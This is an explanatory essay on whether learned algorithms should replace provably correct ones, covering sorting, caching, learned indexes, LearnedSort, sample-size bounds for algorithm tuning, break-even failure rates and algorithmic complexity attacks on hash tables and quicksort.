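# Worst-case guarantees versus measured performance: whether learned algorithms should replace provably correct ones in deployed systems

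## Guarantees, test scores and the ways learning enters an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into a result. Operating systems, databases and networks constantly run a small set of algorithms to sort records, assign jobs to processors, choose which data to keep in fast memory and route traffic. Many of these algorithms have a worst-case guarantee, a statement proven to hold for every permitted input under stated assumptions.

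Machine learning offers another way to get an algorithm. Engineers collect examples of a system's workload, the inputs it receives, and a training or search procedure adjusts a model or program until it does well on them. The result often beats the textbook method on that workload, but it usually comes without a proof. Engineers and theorists disagree about when it should replace the textbook method. Some would choose based on measured performance, some would keep the guarantee, and others would check learned code before deployment or combine a learned component with a proven bound or a safety mechanism.

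Comparing two algorithms is awkward even without machine learning, because almost any two each beat the other on some inputs, as Roughgarden points out in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*. Insertion sort, which moves each item back into its place among the earlier ones, needs only about a million comparisons on a list of a million items that is already in order. Mergesort, in its basic form, needs at least ten million. If the list is in random order, insertion sort needs about 250 billion comparisons, and mergesort still needs no more than 20 million. Worst-case analysis ranks each algorithm by its performance on its worst input of a given size, so mergesort wins. Roughgarden thinks this suits general-purpose code, such as a programming language's default sorting routine, because its users then don't have to work out which inputs matter to them.

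### What a proof can cover

An output guarantee means that the result is correct. A cost guarantee limits the algorithm's time, delay or resource use. A hard constraint is a condition that must never be broken, such as a deadline or a capacity limit. There may or may not be a proof that a given algorithm always meets it.

| Task | Output guarantee | Cost guarantee | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
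| Sorting n items | The list comes back in order, with every item still in it | At most about n log₂ n comparisons | The sort never needs more memory than the device has |
| Scheduling jobs on m identical machines | Every job runs exactly once | The last job ends within 2 − 1/m times the best possible finishing time | A brake-control job ends before its deadline |
| Routing traffic | Every route leads to its destination | Delay stays within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible | No link carries more than its capacity |

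A proof that an algorithm's result is within some factor of the best possible does not by itself ensure that the algorithm meets a hard constraint. Suppose a batch of jobs must finish within 10 milliseconds, the best possible schedule takes 9, and the scheduler is proven to take at most 1.5 times as long as the best. The proof allows 13.5 milliseconds, so the scheduler can satisfy its guarantee and still miss the deadline.

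### Sorting a million items

Sorting shows how much a guarantee of correct output can differ from a guarantee about the amount of work. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the two sorted halves. *2.2 Mergesort*, a page on Princeton University's algorithms textbook site, says mergesort uses at most n log₂ n comparisons on any list of n items. The base-2 logarithm of a million is just under 20, so sorting a million items takes at most about 20 million comparisons. No sorting method that works by comparing items can guarantee substantially fewer.

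Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, moves everything smaller to its left and everything larger to its right, and repeats the procedure on each side. If the pivots fall near the middle, the list breaks up quickly. The plain version always takes the first item as its pivot, and on a list that is already in order this is the worst available choice: nothing is smaller than the pivot, so each round removes one item and leaves all the rest. The comparisons then add up to

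(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2.

Taylor University's course notes, *Quicksort*, trace this on 15 letters in alphabetical order and count 105 comparisons. For a million items, the same sum comes to about 500 billion, or 25,000 times mergesort's limit. Sedgewick and Wayne's lecture slides, *2.3 Quicksort*, assume a laptop that makes 100 million comparisons a second. At that rate, the bad case takes about 83 minutes.

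The list is correctly sorted at the end of those 83 minutes. Plain quicksort guarantees correct output just as mergesort does, but its guarantee on running time is far weaker.

On a real machine, though, the two can interact. Princeton University's *2.3 Quicksort*, the textbook page that goes with the slides, offers downloadable adversarial inputs (inputs built to make an algorithm do badly) for the sorting routine in Java 6. They make the routine take quadratic time, which grows with the square of the list's length, and overflow the memory that holds its pending function calls. A proof of correct output assumes that the program has enough memory and time to finish.

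### Worst, expected and relative cost

Write cost(A, z) for what algorithm A spends on input z. Its worst-case cost at size n is

max cost(A, z), taken over all inputs z of size n.

This is the quantity behind the 20 million and the 500 billion. Expected cost is an average, and it needs a probability distribution D that states how often each input comes up:

Σ D(z) · cost(A, z), summed over all inputs z.

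If every order of a million different items is equally likely, plain quicksort makes about 2n ln n comparisons on average, or 28 million. That figure depends on the assumption of equally likely orders. ICS 311's *Quicksort, Theoretical Limits, and O(n) Sorts*, another set of course notes, covers the case where the assumption fails, and its remedy is to put the randomness into the algorithm. Quicksort can shuffle the list before it starts or choose its pivots at random. The average is then over the algorithm's own random choices, so the figure of 28 million holds for every list of a million different items, including sorted ones.

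Runs of the shuffled version also stay close to that average. Sedgewick and Wayne give a standard deviation of about 0.65n, which is 650,000 comparisons for a million items, and they rate a quadratic run as less likely than a lightning strike on the computer during the sort. They attach a condition: the shuffle must be there and must be free of bugs. So a guarantee about expected cost can be a worst-case guarantee in the full sense, true of every input, provided that the chance sits inside the algorithm. An average over last month's workload has no such standing. (A hybrid called introsort removes even the lightning-strike case, by switching to another method when quicksort's splits go badly.)

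Some algorithms must act before they have seen the whole input. A scheduler places a job when it arrives, without knowing what will arrive next, and a bad outcome may be nobody's fault. Theorists therefore compare such an online algorithm with an ideal rival, OPT, that knows the full sequence in advance. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, define the competitive ratio as the worst-case ratio of the algorithm's cost to this optimum:

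max cost(A, x) / cost(OPT, x), taken over all inputs x.

*On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025) uses a slightly looser definition, in which A is γ-competitive if there is a constant d such that cost(A, x) ≤ γ · cost(OPT, x) + d for every x. The constant absorbs start-up costs that stop mattering on long inputs.

In 1966 Ronald Graham analysed a scheduling rule that gives each new job to the machine with the least work so far. If two identical machines receive jobs of one hour, one hour and two hours, in that order, the rule puts the two short jobs on separate machines. The long job then has to wait for one of them to finish, and the work ends after three hours. With all three jobs known in advance, a scheduler could put both short jobs on one machine and finish in two hours. The ratio between the two times is 3/2, which is the worst possible for two machines under Graham's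 bound of 2 − 1/m, where m is the number of machines.

Some competitive ratios guarantee much less than Graham's, so an engineer gives up much less by dropping them. Caching is an example. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds k blocks of data, called pages, and when it is full it must evict a page to make room for a new one. Roughgarden notes that for any fixed, non-random eviction rule, some sequence of requests misses the cache every time, while a rule with perfect foresight would miss at most once in k requests. If the cache holds 1,000 pages, no such fixed rule can have a competitive ratio below 1,000.

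### Scores on unseen inputs

Without a proof, testers evaluate an algorithm by running it on sample inputs and averaging its performance. This estimates its expected performance under the distribution the samples came from. A learned component must be judged on its out-of-sample performance, meaning its performance on inputs that were not used for training or tuning. A large neural network can have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and Roughgarden warns that such a model can in effect memorise its training data without learning anything that helps on other inputs.

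Distribution shift is a change in the kind or frequency of inputs between training and use, so that D in service differs from D at the time of the test. Worst-case cost does not depend on D, so a shift among permitted inputs does not change it, but expected cost over inputs can change greatly. If plain quicksort passes its tests on shuffled lists and a program upstream then begins to deliver lists already in order, sorting a million items takes 500 billion comparisons instead of 28 million, even though the code is the same.

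Something similar happened to hand-written software. Sedgewick and Wayne reproduce an account by Jon Bentley and Douglas McIlroy of AT&T Bell Laboratories, whose Unix sorting routine had been in use for almost two decades. In 1991 two colleagues found that a sort which should have taken a few minutes was using hours of processor time and would have run for weeks. The cause was a list that rose from 1 to n and then fell back to 1, which nobody had designed to do harm.

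A shift in the data can also weaken one property of a system without affecting another. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. It can return false positives but never false negatives. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) describes a learned version in which a trained model tests each item first, and an ordinary Bloom filter then checks the items the model rejects. The filter holds every member of the set that the model would miss, so no query can produce a false negative. Engineers estimate the false positive rate from test queries when they set the model's threshold, and the rate can rise if future queries do not resemble those.

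### Where the learned part sits

The learned Bloom filter keeps one of its guarantees because of where its designers put the model. Learning can enter an algorithm in three places, and each puts different guarantees at risk.

A learned policy is a trained model that makes the decisions itself while the system runs. In a scheduler, it would look at the queue and the machines and place each job. The output guarantee may well survive, because the surrounding program can offer the model only valid choices, so that every job still runs exactly once. A model that wrote out a sorted list by itself would have no such protection and could drop an item. The cost guarantee is lost, because Graham's proof depends on each job going to the least loaded machine, and a model is useful only if it departs from that rule. On some unfamiliar input it might put every job on one machine, and with m machines the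 work can then take m times as long as it should. Hard constraints are also at risk, because a model with a low average delay in testing can still miss an occasional deadline. Enforcing them requires something outside the model, such as a guard, which is a simple trusted mechanism that can block or replace the model's decisions.

A learned model can also supply a prediction to a classical algorithm that still makes the decisions. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii give the example of searching a sorted list. Binary search checks the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target and repeats, which takes about 20 checks in a list of a million. With a prediction of the target's position, the search starts there, moves outward in steps that double in length until it passes the target, and then runs binary search on the stretch in between. If the prediction is off by η places, this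 takes about 2 log₂ η checks. An error of 8 places therefore requires about six checks, while an error of nearly a million places, the worst case for this list, requires about 40, twice as many as ordinary binary search.

This design keeps the output guarantee, because the search still ends only when it has found the item or shown that it is absent. The running-time guarantee is looser by a factor of two. The loss is this small because of how the design uses predictions. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar show that an online algorithm that uses its predictions naively can lose its bound altogether. Theorists in this field therefore report two competitive ratios, consistency for perfect predictions and robustness for arbitrarily bad ones.

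Learning can also finish before the system starts. An automated search tries many candidate programs, and engineers pick one and deploy it as ordinary code that no longer changes. The output guarantee is the first concern, because the search keeps programs that pass its tests, and such a program may still mis-sort a list that nobody tried. But engineers can inspect fixed code. Eight different items have only 40,320 possible orders, so a computer can quickly test a routine that sorts exactly eight items by comparing them on every order. Twenty items have more than two billion billion orders, so testing covers only a tiny fraction of them and the guarantee requires a proof. The guarantee on running time follows the same pattern. Engineers can count the steps in a short routine without loops, while longer code needs an argument that covers every input.

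Programmers were trading guarantees for speed long before they had learned components. Sedgewick and Wayne estimate that a laptop sorts a million items in 0.6 seconds with quicksort and in one second with mergesort. Quicksort makes more comparisons, but it is faster because it moves less data and uses the cache better. C, C++ and Java 6 all adopted versions of quicksort, which keep the guarantee of correct output but lack mergesort's worst-case limit on running time. The gain was about 40 per cent of the running time, and the evidence combined timings with mathematical analysis. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how often bad inputs turn up and how much harm each one does. Anyone proposing to replace a proven algorithm with a learned one likewise needs to state which guarantee would be lost, what would be gained and what the evidence is.

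## The case for choosing by measured performance

Supporters of measured performance argue that a worst-case guarantee often protects a system against inputs it will never receive, and that this protection worsens performance on the inputs it does receive. They would rather test the candidate algorithms on real workloads and deploy the top performer. They first point to problems where worst-case guarantees are poor predictors of which algorithm works best.

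### Where the worst case misleads

Textbooks recommend managing a cache with the least recently used (LRU) rule, which evicts the page that has gone longest without a request when the cache is full. A simpler rule, first in first out (FIFO), evicts the page that entered the cache earliest. Suppose a cache holds three pages and a program requests four, A, B, C and D, in that order in an endless loop. Once the cache is full, both rules always evict the page the program needs next. Every non-random rule has such a sequence, because with k slots and k + 1 pages one page is always outside the cache, and an adversary can work out which one and request it.

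Both rules therefore have a worst-case miss rate of 100 per cent. They also have the same competitive ratio, k. Yet LRU usually misses less often in practice. Roughgarden attributes this to locality of reference, the tendency of programs to return to pages they used recently. An analysis that treats all possible sequences equally cannot take this into account.

Roughgarden's own remedy is a proof that assumes more realistic requests. Suppose that any w requests in a row touch at most √w different pages, so that a million requests touch at most a thousand. Under this limit, LRU with a cache of 10,000 pages misses on at most 1 per cent of requests, and no other non-random rule can guarantee a lower rate. FIFO has a worse guarantee for some limits of this kind. Theory can therefore rank the two rules once someone has described what real requests look like, but programmers had already found by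 measurement that LRU was better.

Linear programming is a more embarrassing case. The task is to maximise a quantity, such as a factory's profit, subject to limits that are all linear. The simplex method dates from the 1940s and routinely solves problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The ellipsoid method, which came later, has a proven polynomial limit on its running time, but it is much slower than simplex on real problems. An engineer who had gone by the worst case would have picked the wrong one. (Interior-point methods, a few years later still, combined a polynomial limit with competitive speed, so the conflict did not last for ever.)

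Piotr Indyk, a computer scientist at MIT, calls design for the worst case paranoid. "In real life", he says in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Reimagines the Building Blocks of Computing*, "inputs are not generally generated by adversaries." Indyk works on algorithms that combine predictions with proofs, so he is objecting to designing only for the worst case. His remark applies better to a company's payroll database than to a public web server, which has many more adversaries.

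There is also an economic argument from Tim Kraska of MIT, the leading advocate of learned components in databases. In *Towards instance-optimized data systems* (2021), he points out that a team building a database for a single purpose, such as Walmart's online transactions on Black Friday, would design it very differently from a general-purpose product. Nobody can afford to do that for every customer, because building a database takes hundreds of engineers, so Kraska wants software that adapts itself to each workload automatically.

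Kraska thinks a model can replace an algorithm entirely only in some restricted problems, usually where the existing algorithm is already a heuristic, a rule with no proof that it always gives good results. Replacing a heuristic gives up few guarantees, if any. Scheduling is one of his examples, and Decima, a learned scheduler for computing clusters, belongs to this group. For other problems, he favours embedding a model inside a conventional algorithm that still ensures correct output. His best-known examples are an index and a sorting routine.

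### How a learned index finds a record

A database index lets a program find a record without reading the whole table. The standard index for sorted data is the B-tree. At each level of the tree, the search compares the key the program wants, such as a date or an account number, with stored keys and moves to a smaller region. With a hundred branches to choose from at each level, the region shrinks from 100 million records to a million, then to 10,000, then to 100.

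Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, observed that a B-tree is in effect already a model. It takes a key and returns an approximate position, with an error no larger than one page of records. Any other model that bounds its error could do the same job. The position of a key in a sorted list is

position = F(key) × N,

where N is the number of records and F is the cumulative distribution function, the share of stored keys that are less than or equal to the given one. If F is 0.25 in a list of 200 million, the record is near position 50 million. When the keys are the whole numbers from one million to two million, F is a straight line and a single subtraction gives the exact answer. A B-tree would still work through its levels, because it makes no use of the pattern.

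Real keys are less regular. Kraska and colleagues first trained one small neural network on 200 million timestamps from a web server's log, and each prediction took more than 250 times as long as a B-tree lookup. Much of that time was overhead from the machine-learning software they used. The rest of the difficulty came from the data, because a plot of F looks smooth from a distance but jagged up close. A single model can therefore easily narrow 100 million positions to 10,000 but struggles to narrow them to 100.

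They therefore arranged many simple models in two layers, a design they call a recursive model index. To build and use one:

1. Sort the records by key. A database that answers range queries, such as "all orders in March", has to do this anyway.
2. Train one model on all the keys to give a rough position.
3. Use the rough position to assign each key to one of thousands of second-layer models, and train each of these, usually a straight line, on its own keys.
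4. Run the finished index on every stored key. For each second-layer model, record the furthest it overshoots and the furthest it undershoots.
5. To look up a key, run the top model, run the second-layer model that it selects, and search between the two recorded limits with binary search.

Step 4 preserves the output guarantee. The builder has checked every key in the table, so a stored key cannot lie outside its search region. The index has to work only for those keys, so unlike most learned systems it does not have to generalise from examples to new cases. Kraska notes that overfitting can even help when the data do not change. A search for a key that is absent from the table can end at the wrong neighbour if the model's predictions sometimes fall as the key rises, so the program widens the region whenever its answer lies on the edge.

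The guarantee on lookup time weakens only a little. If a model fits badly, its search region may cover much of the table, but binary search over all 200 million records takes at most 28 checks. Kraska and colleagues also describe a hybrid that replaces any second-layer model with a B-tree when its error exceeds a set limit. On data with no pattern to learn, the hybrid becomes almost entirely a B-tree.

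### What the index measurements found

In the 2017 tests, the fastest B-tree took 265 nanoseconds to find a key in a table of map longitudes, and the fastest learned index took 82. Both the "up to 70 per cent" faster figure and the claim of about three times as fast come from this result. On the web server's timestamps, which follow lectures, lunch breaks and holidays and are hard to predict, the best learned index took 126 nanoseconds, against 260 for the B-tree. The learned indexes also took up 3 megabytes or less, against about 13 for the B-tree. The speedup was much smaller for text keys. On 10 million document identifiers from a Google product, the best learned index took 1,155 nanoseconds and the best B-tree 1,247, and several other learned versions were slower than the B-tree.

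Kraska and colleagues did not propose to abandon conventional indexes, and their tests covered only data that sat in memory and never changed. Critics soon asked whether a better conventional index would close the gap. Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, set up a common test with tuned versions of both kinds. Kraska was part of this team, so the test was not independent, but the team published the code. They used four real data sets of 200 million keys each and left out synthetic data, because a model can learn an artificial distribution too easily. On a version of the Amazon book data with shorter keys, the fastest configuration of each method gave these results:

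| Method | Time per lookup | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search, no index | 742 ns | none |
| B-tree | 482 ns | 166 MB |
| Learned index (recursive model) | 181 ns | 48 MB |
| Hash table (Robin Hood) | 94 ns | 6,144 MB |

The hash table is fastest, but it takes up over a hundred times as much memory as the learned index and cannot answer range queries. On three of the four data sets, learned indexes offered the best combinations of speed and size over most or all of the size range. The exception was a set of locations from OpenStreetMap. Its makers had used a winding curve to give each location a single number, which scrambled the local pattern and left the models little to learn. On that data set, a plain lookup table beat both learned and conventional indexes at nearly every size.

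The benchmark also overturned a published result that PGM, a rival learned index, beat the recursive model index. Marcus and colleagues found PGM significantly slower on three data sets and slightly slower on the fourth. They traced the discrepancy to missing optimisations in the version of the recursive model index that the PGM team had written for comparison. Anyone who chooses by measured performance therefore has to trust that somebody tuned the comparator properly.

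Later designs removed some of the original limits. The 2017 index could not accept new records, but *ALEX* (2019) presented one that could. By 2021 Kraska had counted more than 50 variants. He also reported that Google had put learned indexes into Bigtable, its large storage system, and raised throughput by up to two times, mostly because a smaller index saved a disk read and the work of decompressing the data. This is better evidence for deployment than a lookup benchmark on a test machine, but it comes from the approach's main advocate, and he gives only the maximum gain.

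### Sorting with a model

Sorting is a harder test because the time spent training the model counts toward the sorting time. *The Case for a Learned Sorting Algorithm* (Kristo, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) introduced LearnedSort, which uses the same formula for position. With a perfect model, a program could read each item once and write it directly into its final place. The researchers simulated this with a billion shuffled whole numbers, each equal to its own final position. It took 38.7 seconds, while a well-tuned radix sort, which sorts by groups of digits, took 37.5. The simulated sort was no faster, despite its perfect predictions, because writing to scattered places in memory is slow.

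LearnedSort therefore moves items in stages that suit the processor's cache. It sorts a 1 per cent sample of the list with a conventional routine and fits a layered model to it. The model assigns every item to one of about a thousand large buckets, and the program divides these again until each bucket has room for about a hundred items. The model then predicts exact positions within each bucket. Finally, an insertion sort repairs any remaining errors, which is fast because almost everything is already in order.

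Buckets also help with collisions. Even a perfect model of the distribution that produced the numbers would send about 37 per cent of them to positions already taken. With buckets of a hundred, only about 4 per cent of the numbers overflow. The program puts these in a "spill bucket", sorts them conventionally and merges them with the rest at the end.

LearnedSort's output is correct however bad its model is, because insertion sort and the final merge do not rely on the model. The running time does depend on the model, and Kristo and colleagues give the worst case as quadratic, like that of plain quicksort, if the model can place a larger item before a smaller one. Their main comparator, the C++ library's std::sort, is an introsort and so avoids quadratic time. LearnedSort gives up that guarantee, but it was on average 3.38 times as fast as std::sort in their 2020 tests, which went up to a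 billion numbers from a normal distribution. It was also 1.49 times as fast as radix sort and 1.31 times as fast as IS⁴o, a highly tuned relative of quicksort.

LearnedSort performed poorly on lists with many duplicates. Equal items get equal predictions and land in the same bucket, which overflows while others stay nearly empty. The spill bucket then grows, and std::sort does much of the sorting. Sorting usually began to slow when duplicates made up more than half the list, and at 72 per cent the sorting rate had fallen by 22 per cent. Kristo, Vaidya and Kraska (2021), in *Defeating duplicates*, pointed out that the data sets in the original tests had contained almost no duplicates. Real data often contain many, and some of the columns they tested next, such as taxi trip distances, consisted almost entirely of repeats.

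Their redesign, LearnedSort 2.0, builds each bucket from small fragments of a hundred items and adds fragments as the bucket fills, so nothing overflows. It also skips any bucket whose items are all equal. On lists with many duplicates it ran 4.78 times as fast as the original on average, and on other lists 1.6 times as fast. The researchers reported that it also outperformed the other sorting algorithms. They left out lists that were already sorted, were in reverse order or contained only one repeated value, reasoning that a simple check at the start would catch them.

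An outside test was less favourable. In *Towards Parallel Learned Sorting*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of British Columbia, Carvalho (2022) adapted and reran the benchmark from the redesign. LearnedSort 2.0 was fastest on synthetic data but fourth on real data, where a radix sort called IPS²Ra came first. It also lost to std::sort on one artificial list in which the same values recur in a fixed cycle. LearnedSort 2.0 ran on only one processor core, and on several cores the fastest choice was IPS⁴o, the parallel version of IS⁴o.

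An undergraduate thesis is a modest source, but this one's result is consistent with the warning of Marcus and colleagues that synthetic data make learned methods look better than they are. On the evidence up to 2022, the case for learned indexes on stable data is fairly strong, but the case for learned sorting is weaker because well-tuned conventional routines had matched its performance on real data.

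### How many test inputs are enough

Michael Mitzenmacher, an expert on Bloom filters at Harvard, found the learned-index work exciting but unsatisfying. He told Quanta Magazine that its experiments showed the new structures worked better, but he questioned what exactly that meant. Data-driven algorithm design, a branch of theory, partly answers his question. Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden gave it a statistical foundation, and Maria-Florina Balcan and her co-authors extended it to clustering, DNA alignment and other tasks. In the lecture slides *Approximation Guarantees for Data-Driven Algorithm Design*, Blum says companies already tune algorithms on typical inputs, and asks what theorists can say about the practice.

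The procedure is simple. Engineers choose a family of algorithms, often one algorithm with an adjustable setting. They collect m sample inputs, run every candidate on all of them and deploy the one with the lowest average cost. The risk is that the winner was merely lucky on the sample. Theory limits this risk if

m ≥ c · (H/ε)² · (d + ln(1/δ)).

Here H is the highest cost a single run can have, ε is the error the engineers will tolerate, δ is the chance they accept of drawing a misleading sample, d measures how varied the family is, and c is a fixed constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's average cost on the sample then lies within ε of its expected cost. The winner's expected cost is therefore at most ε above its sample average. That average is no higher than the sample average of the best candidate, which is at most ε above the best candidate's expected cost. So the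 winner's expected cost is within 2ε of the best in the family.

For a finite family, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding gives actual numbers. With M candidates it is enough to have

m ≥ (H²/2ε²) · ln(2M/δ).

Suppose there are 100 candidate settings, no run lasts longer than one second, and the engineers want 99 per cent confidence and an ε of 0.01 seconds. They need about 50,000 sample inputs. With 10,000 candidate settings they need about 73,000, which is less than 50 per cent more for a hundred times as many settings. The maximum length of a run matters far more. With 100 settings, raising it from one second to 100 seconds multiplies the requirement by 10,000, to about 500 million inputs, so the bound is most useful where no single run can take very long.

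Many families are infinite because a setting can take any value in a range. For these families, d, called the pseudo-dimension, replaces the number of candidates. An algorithm succeeds on an input if its performance meets a threshold chosen for that input. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of inputs for which, with suitable thresholds, the algorithms in the family can produce every possible pattern of successes and failures.

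The knapsack problem shows why the pseudo-dimension d can be small. Each item has a value v and a size s, and a greedy rule packs items in order of the score v/s^ρ. The rule ranks items by value alone when ρ is 0, and by value per unit of size when ρ is 1. As ρ changes, the rule behaves differently only when two items swap places in the ranking, and any given pair swaps at most once. A thousand items form about half a million pairs, so this infinite family of rules has at most about half a million distinct behaviours on each input. Each added input doubles the number of patterns the family would have to produce, but the number of behaviours grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, so d cannot exceed about two dozen for inputs of a thousand items. A large neural network has a far higher pseudo-dimension and needs a larger sample as a result.

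This guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs, so engineers do not need to know the distribution. But they must draw the sample inputs independently from one fixed distribution, and future inputs must come from the same one. Fifty thousand requests from a single busy afternoon would not qualify, because neighbouring requests resemble each other and other days may differ. The guarantee also concerns average performance and compares the winner only with other members of the family, so if every member performs poorly, the winner will too.

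Some results do without independent draws, though for narrower problems. Blum considers algorithms that finish sooner when they start near the right answer. Let d(a, b) now stand for the cost of starting at a when the answer is b. The rule he analyses starts each new problem from the answer to the previous one. He compares it with an ideal rival that chooses its starting points c₁, c₂ and so on in hindsight, but has to pay for moving from each to the next. If the answers are s₁, s₂ and so on, the triangle inequality gives

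d(s₁, s₂) ≤ d(s₁, c₁) + d(c₁, c₂) + d(c₂, s₂).

Adding up these inequalities over the whole sequence counts each distance between an answer and the rival's starting point at most twice, and each of the rival's moves once. The simple rule's total is therefore at most twice the rival's for any sequence of problems, even one an adversary picks. If the rival may keep k starting points at once, the known bounds are looser and grow with a power of k.

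### The break-even failure rate

Average performance is the right measure only for someone who will accept an occasional bad run in return for many good ones. Ryan Marcus, the index benchmark's lead author, built an online demonstration of this trade, *Machine learning for systems*. For each list, a small neural network chooses between quicksort, insertion sort and bubble sort, and it learns from the time each choice takes. After about 250 lists it usually chooses well, but now and then a retrained version makes terrible choices for a while, because the system has to try things to learn. The page describes this as "trading worst-case performance for average-case performance", and presents the program as an illustration rather than a practical tool.

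Simple arithmetic shows when such a trade pays. Let g be the gain from the learned algorithm on a normal use, L the loss when it fails, and p the probability of failure, with g and L in the same units. The average benefit per use is

(1 − p) · g − p · L,

which is positive when

p < g/(g + L).

If std::sort takes one second to sort a list, LearnedSort, at 3.38 times the speed, would take about 0.3 seconds, so g is 0.7. If a failure adds 100 seconds, the threshold is 0.7/100.7, or about 0.7 per cent, so replacing std::sort saves time on average as long as fewer than one sort in 144 fails. If a failure adds 5,000 seconds, about the 83 minutes that plain quicksort needs for a million already sorted items, the threshold falls to roughly one in 7,000.

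Google reports that a scheduling rule found by its AlphaEvolve system frees 0.7 per cent of its data-centre capacity. Suppose each failure of such a rule loses a full day's capacity. The rule then frees more capacity than it loses if it fails on fewer than 0.7 per cent of days, or about five days in two years.

Supporters of measured performance answer the demand for a guarantee with this formula. A proof sets p to zero for one kind of failure, and the formula gives the value of doing so. When g is large and L is modest, insisting on the proof wastes resources every day, and the total exceeds the loss it prevents. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on five assumptions.

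1. Inputs keep their distribution. Engineers estimate p and g from past inputs, and both can change when the workload does. DOTE, a system that learns from past traffic how to route data through a network, depends on future traffic resembling what it learned from.

2. Nobody chooses inputs against the algorithm. An input that turns up once in a million lists by chance can turn up every time if someone profits from sending it. Researchers have slowed learned indexes by planting keys that spoil the model's fit.

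3. Losses are bounded. The formula needs a finite L that somebody can estimate. If the worst failure has no known limit, or breaks a hard constraint that nobody is willing to price, no positive p is demonstrably low enough.

4. Failures are independent. Suppose p is 0.5 per cent and a company runs 10,000 sorts of the kind above. With independent failures it can expect about 50, give or take 7 or so, and a net saving of nearly 2,000 seconds. If all the sorts share one model and fail together, the average is the same, but the company has a one in 200 chance of losing a million seconds at once. An average is little comfort to a firm that cannot survive the bad draw.

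5. Those who gain also bear the loss. The formula subtracts L from g as if both belonged to one party. If a cloud company keeps the savings and its customers suffer the delays, the sum can be positive while the customers are worse off, and the company has little reason to measure p carefully.

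## The case for keeping the guarantee

Engineers who want to keep proven algorithms make four main arguments. Attackers can deliberately send the worst input, other software depends on the guarantee, some requirements must always be met no matter how much average performance improves, and the protection often adds very little overhead. Their opponents reply that a proof applies to an idealised program, which can differ from the one customers run.

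### Inputs chosen to do harm

A hash table lets a program find a stored item almost immediately. A hash function turns each key, such as a name or network address, into a number that selects one of many buckets. When several keys share a bucket, the table links them in a chain and searches it one item at a time. Ordinary keys spread out, so the chains stay short. If every key lands in the same bucket, adding n items takes about n²/2 steps, because the table compares each new key with all the earlier ones.

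Random keys practically never all land in the same bucket of a hash table. With a thousand buckets, the probability that ten random keys all share one is (1/1000)⁹, or one in a billion billion billion. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, produced such collisions deliberately. Perl, a programming language with built-in hash tables, computed a key's hash by reading one character at a time and updating a running value. In half an hour of computing, Crosby and Wallach found 46 eight-letter strings that take this value from zero back to zero. Any sequence of these strings also ends at zero, so joining them in threes gave 46³, or about 97,000, different keys with the same hash.

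Perl 5.6.1 needed 6,506 seconds, nearly two hours, to insert about 90,000 keys built to collide under its hash function. It took less than two seconds to insert a similar set built against the hash function of Perl 5.8.0, so the collisions alone explain the delay. The researchers also attacked Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders. A stream of packets that a dial-up modem could send made Bro drop 71 per cent of its traffic, which would give an intruder a good chance of getting in unseen. Squid, a web cache, took only 38 per cent longer than usual when attacked.

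The attack requires a fixed, known hash function and a program that accepts enough keys from the attacker. Crosby and Wallach note that some programs escape the attack only because their keys are too short to offer many collisions, and that the longer network addresses of IPv6 would make more collisions possible. A program can therefore become vulnerable without any change to its code. The problem persisted after publication, and in 2011 Alexander Klink and a colleague demonstrated the same attack on web servers, as *Efficiently Generating Python Hash Collisions* (2019) recounts.

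Sorting has a similar weakness. In the late 1990s Douglas McIlroy published a program that makes almost any quicksort take quadratic time. It supplies the result of each comparison as the sort runs, and sets an item's value only when a comparison depends on it. It can then make every pivot one of the smallest items left, which is a bad case for quicksort. According to *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022), an engineer's account of replacing a widely used sorting routine, McIlroy's work influenced the C++ standard. Since 2011 the standard has required std::sort to use on the order of n log n comparisons even in the worst case. Before that, it required this only on average.

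Judged by its past inputs, Perl's hash table had a failure rate close to zero until the day somebody sent the 97,000 keys.

### Software that relies on other software

Programmers who wrote Perl scripts did not choose Perl's hash function, and many may not have known it had one. The secure-programming guide *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* warns that many higher-level functions depend on basic algorithms like this one. At Google, for example, the library that encodes messages between programs calls std::sort to put a message's fields in order, so a program that only sends messages is still exposed to the sorting routine's worst case.

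Worst-case guarantees on running time are easy to combine. If one step takes at most 10 milliseconds and the next takes at most 20, together they take at most 30. Success rates measured in tests combine much less well. Suppose a request passes through 100 components, and each stays within its time limit on 99 per cent of requests. If the failures are independent, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of requests stay within every limit. A failure rate acceptable to the team responsible for one component may therefore be unacceptable to the people who assemble the system.

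Other software can also come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised. The C++ standard doesn't specify the order in which std::sort leaves equal items. When Google's engineers changed the routine, equal items came out in a different order, and tests that compared a program's output with a stored copy began to fail. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* cites Hyrum's Law, which holds that with enough users, every observable behaviour will have somebody depending on it. The team added a debugging mode that shuffles the list before each sort to expose such dependence early.

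Hyrum's Law weakens the argument a little, because a system can keep its written guarantee and still change behaviour that users rely on. It is also a reason for caution about a component that its owners retrain every month, since each new version could change undocumented behaviour.

### Requirements that an average cannot offset

Suppose a control program must produce an answer every 10 milliseconds. Algorithm A always takes 8 milliseconds. Algorithm B takes 2 milliseconds, but once in a million runs it takes 50. B is four times as fast on average, but at 100 runs a second it misses a deadline about every 2.8 hours. The extra speed doesn't help, because the next step can't start until the 10 milliseconds have passed.

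An engineer with a requirement like this looks for the algorithm with the lowest average cost among those that satisfy

cost(A, z) ≤ T for every permitted input z,

where T is the time limit. An algorithm that breaks the condition is out, whatever its average, so the break-even formula has no role here.

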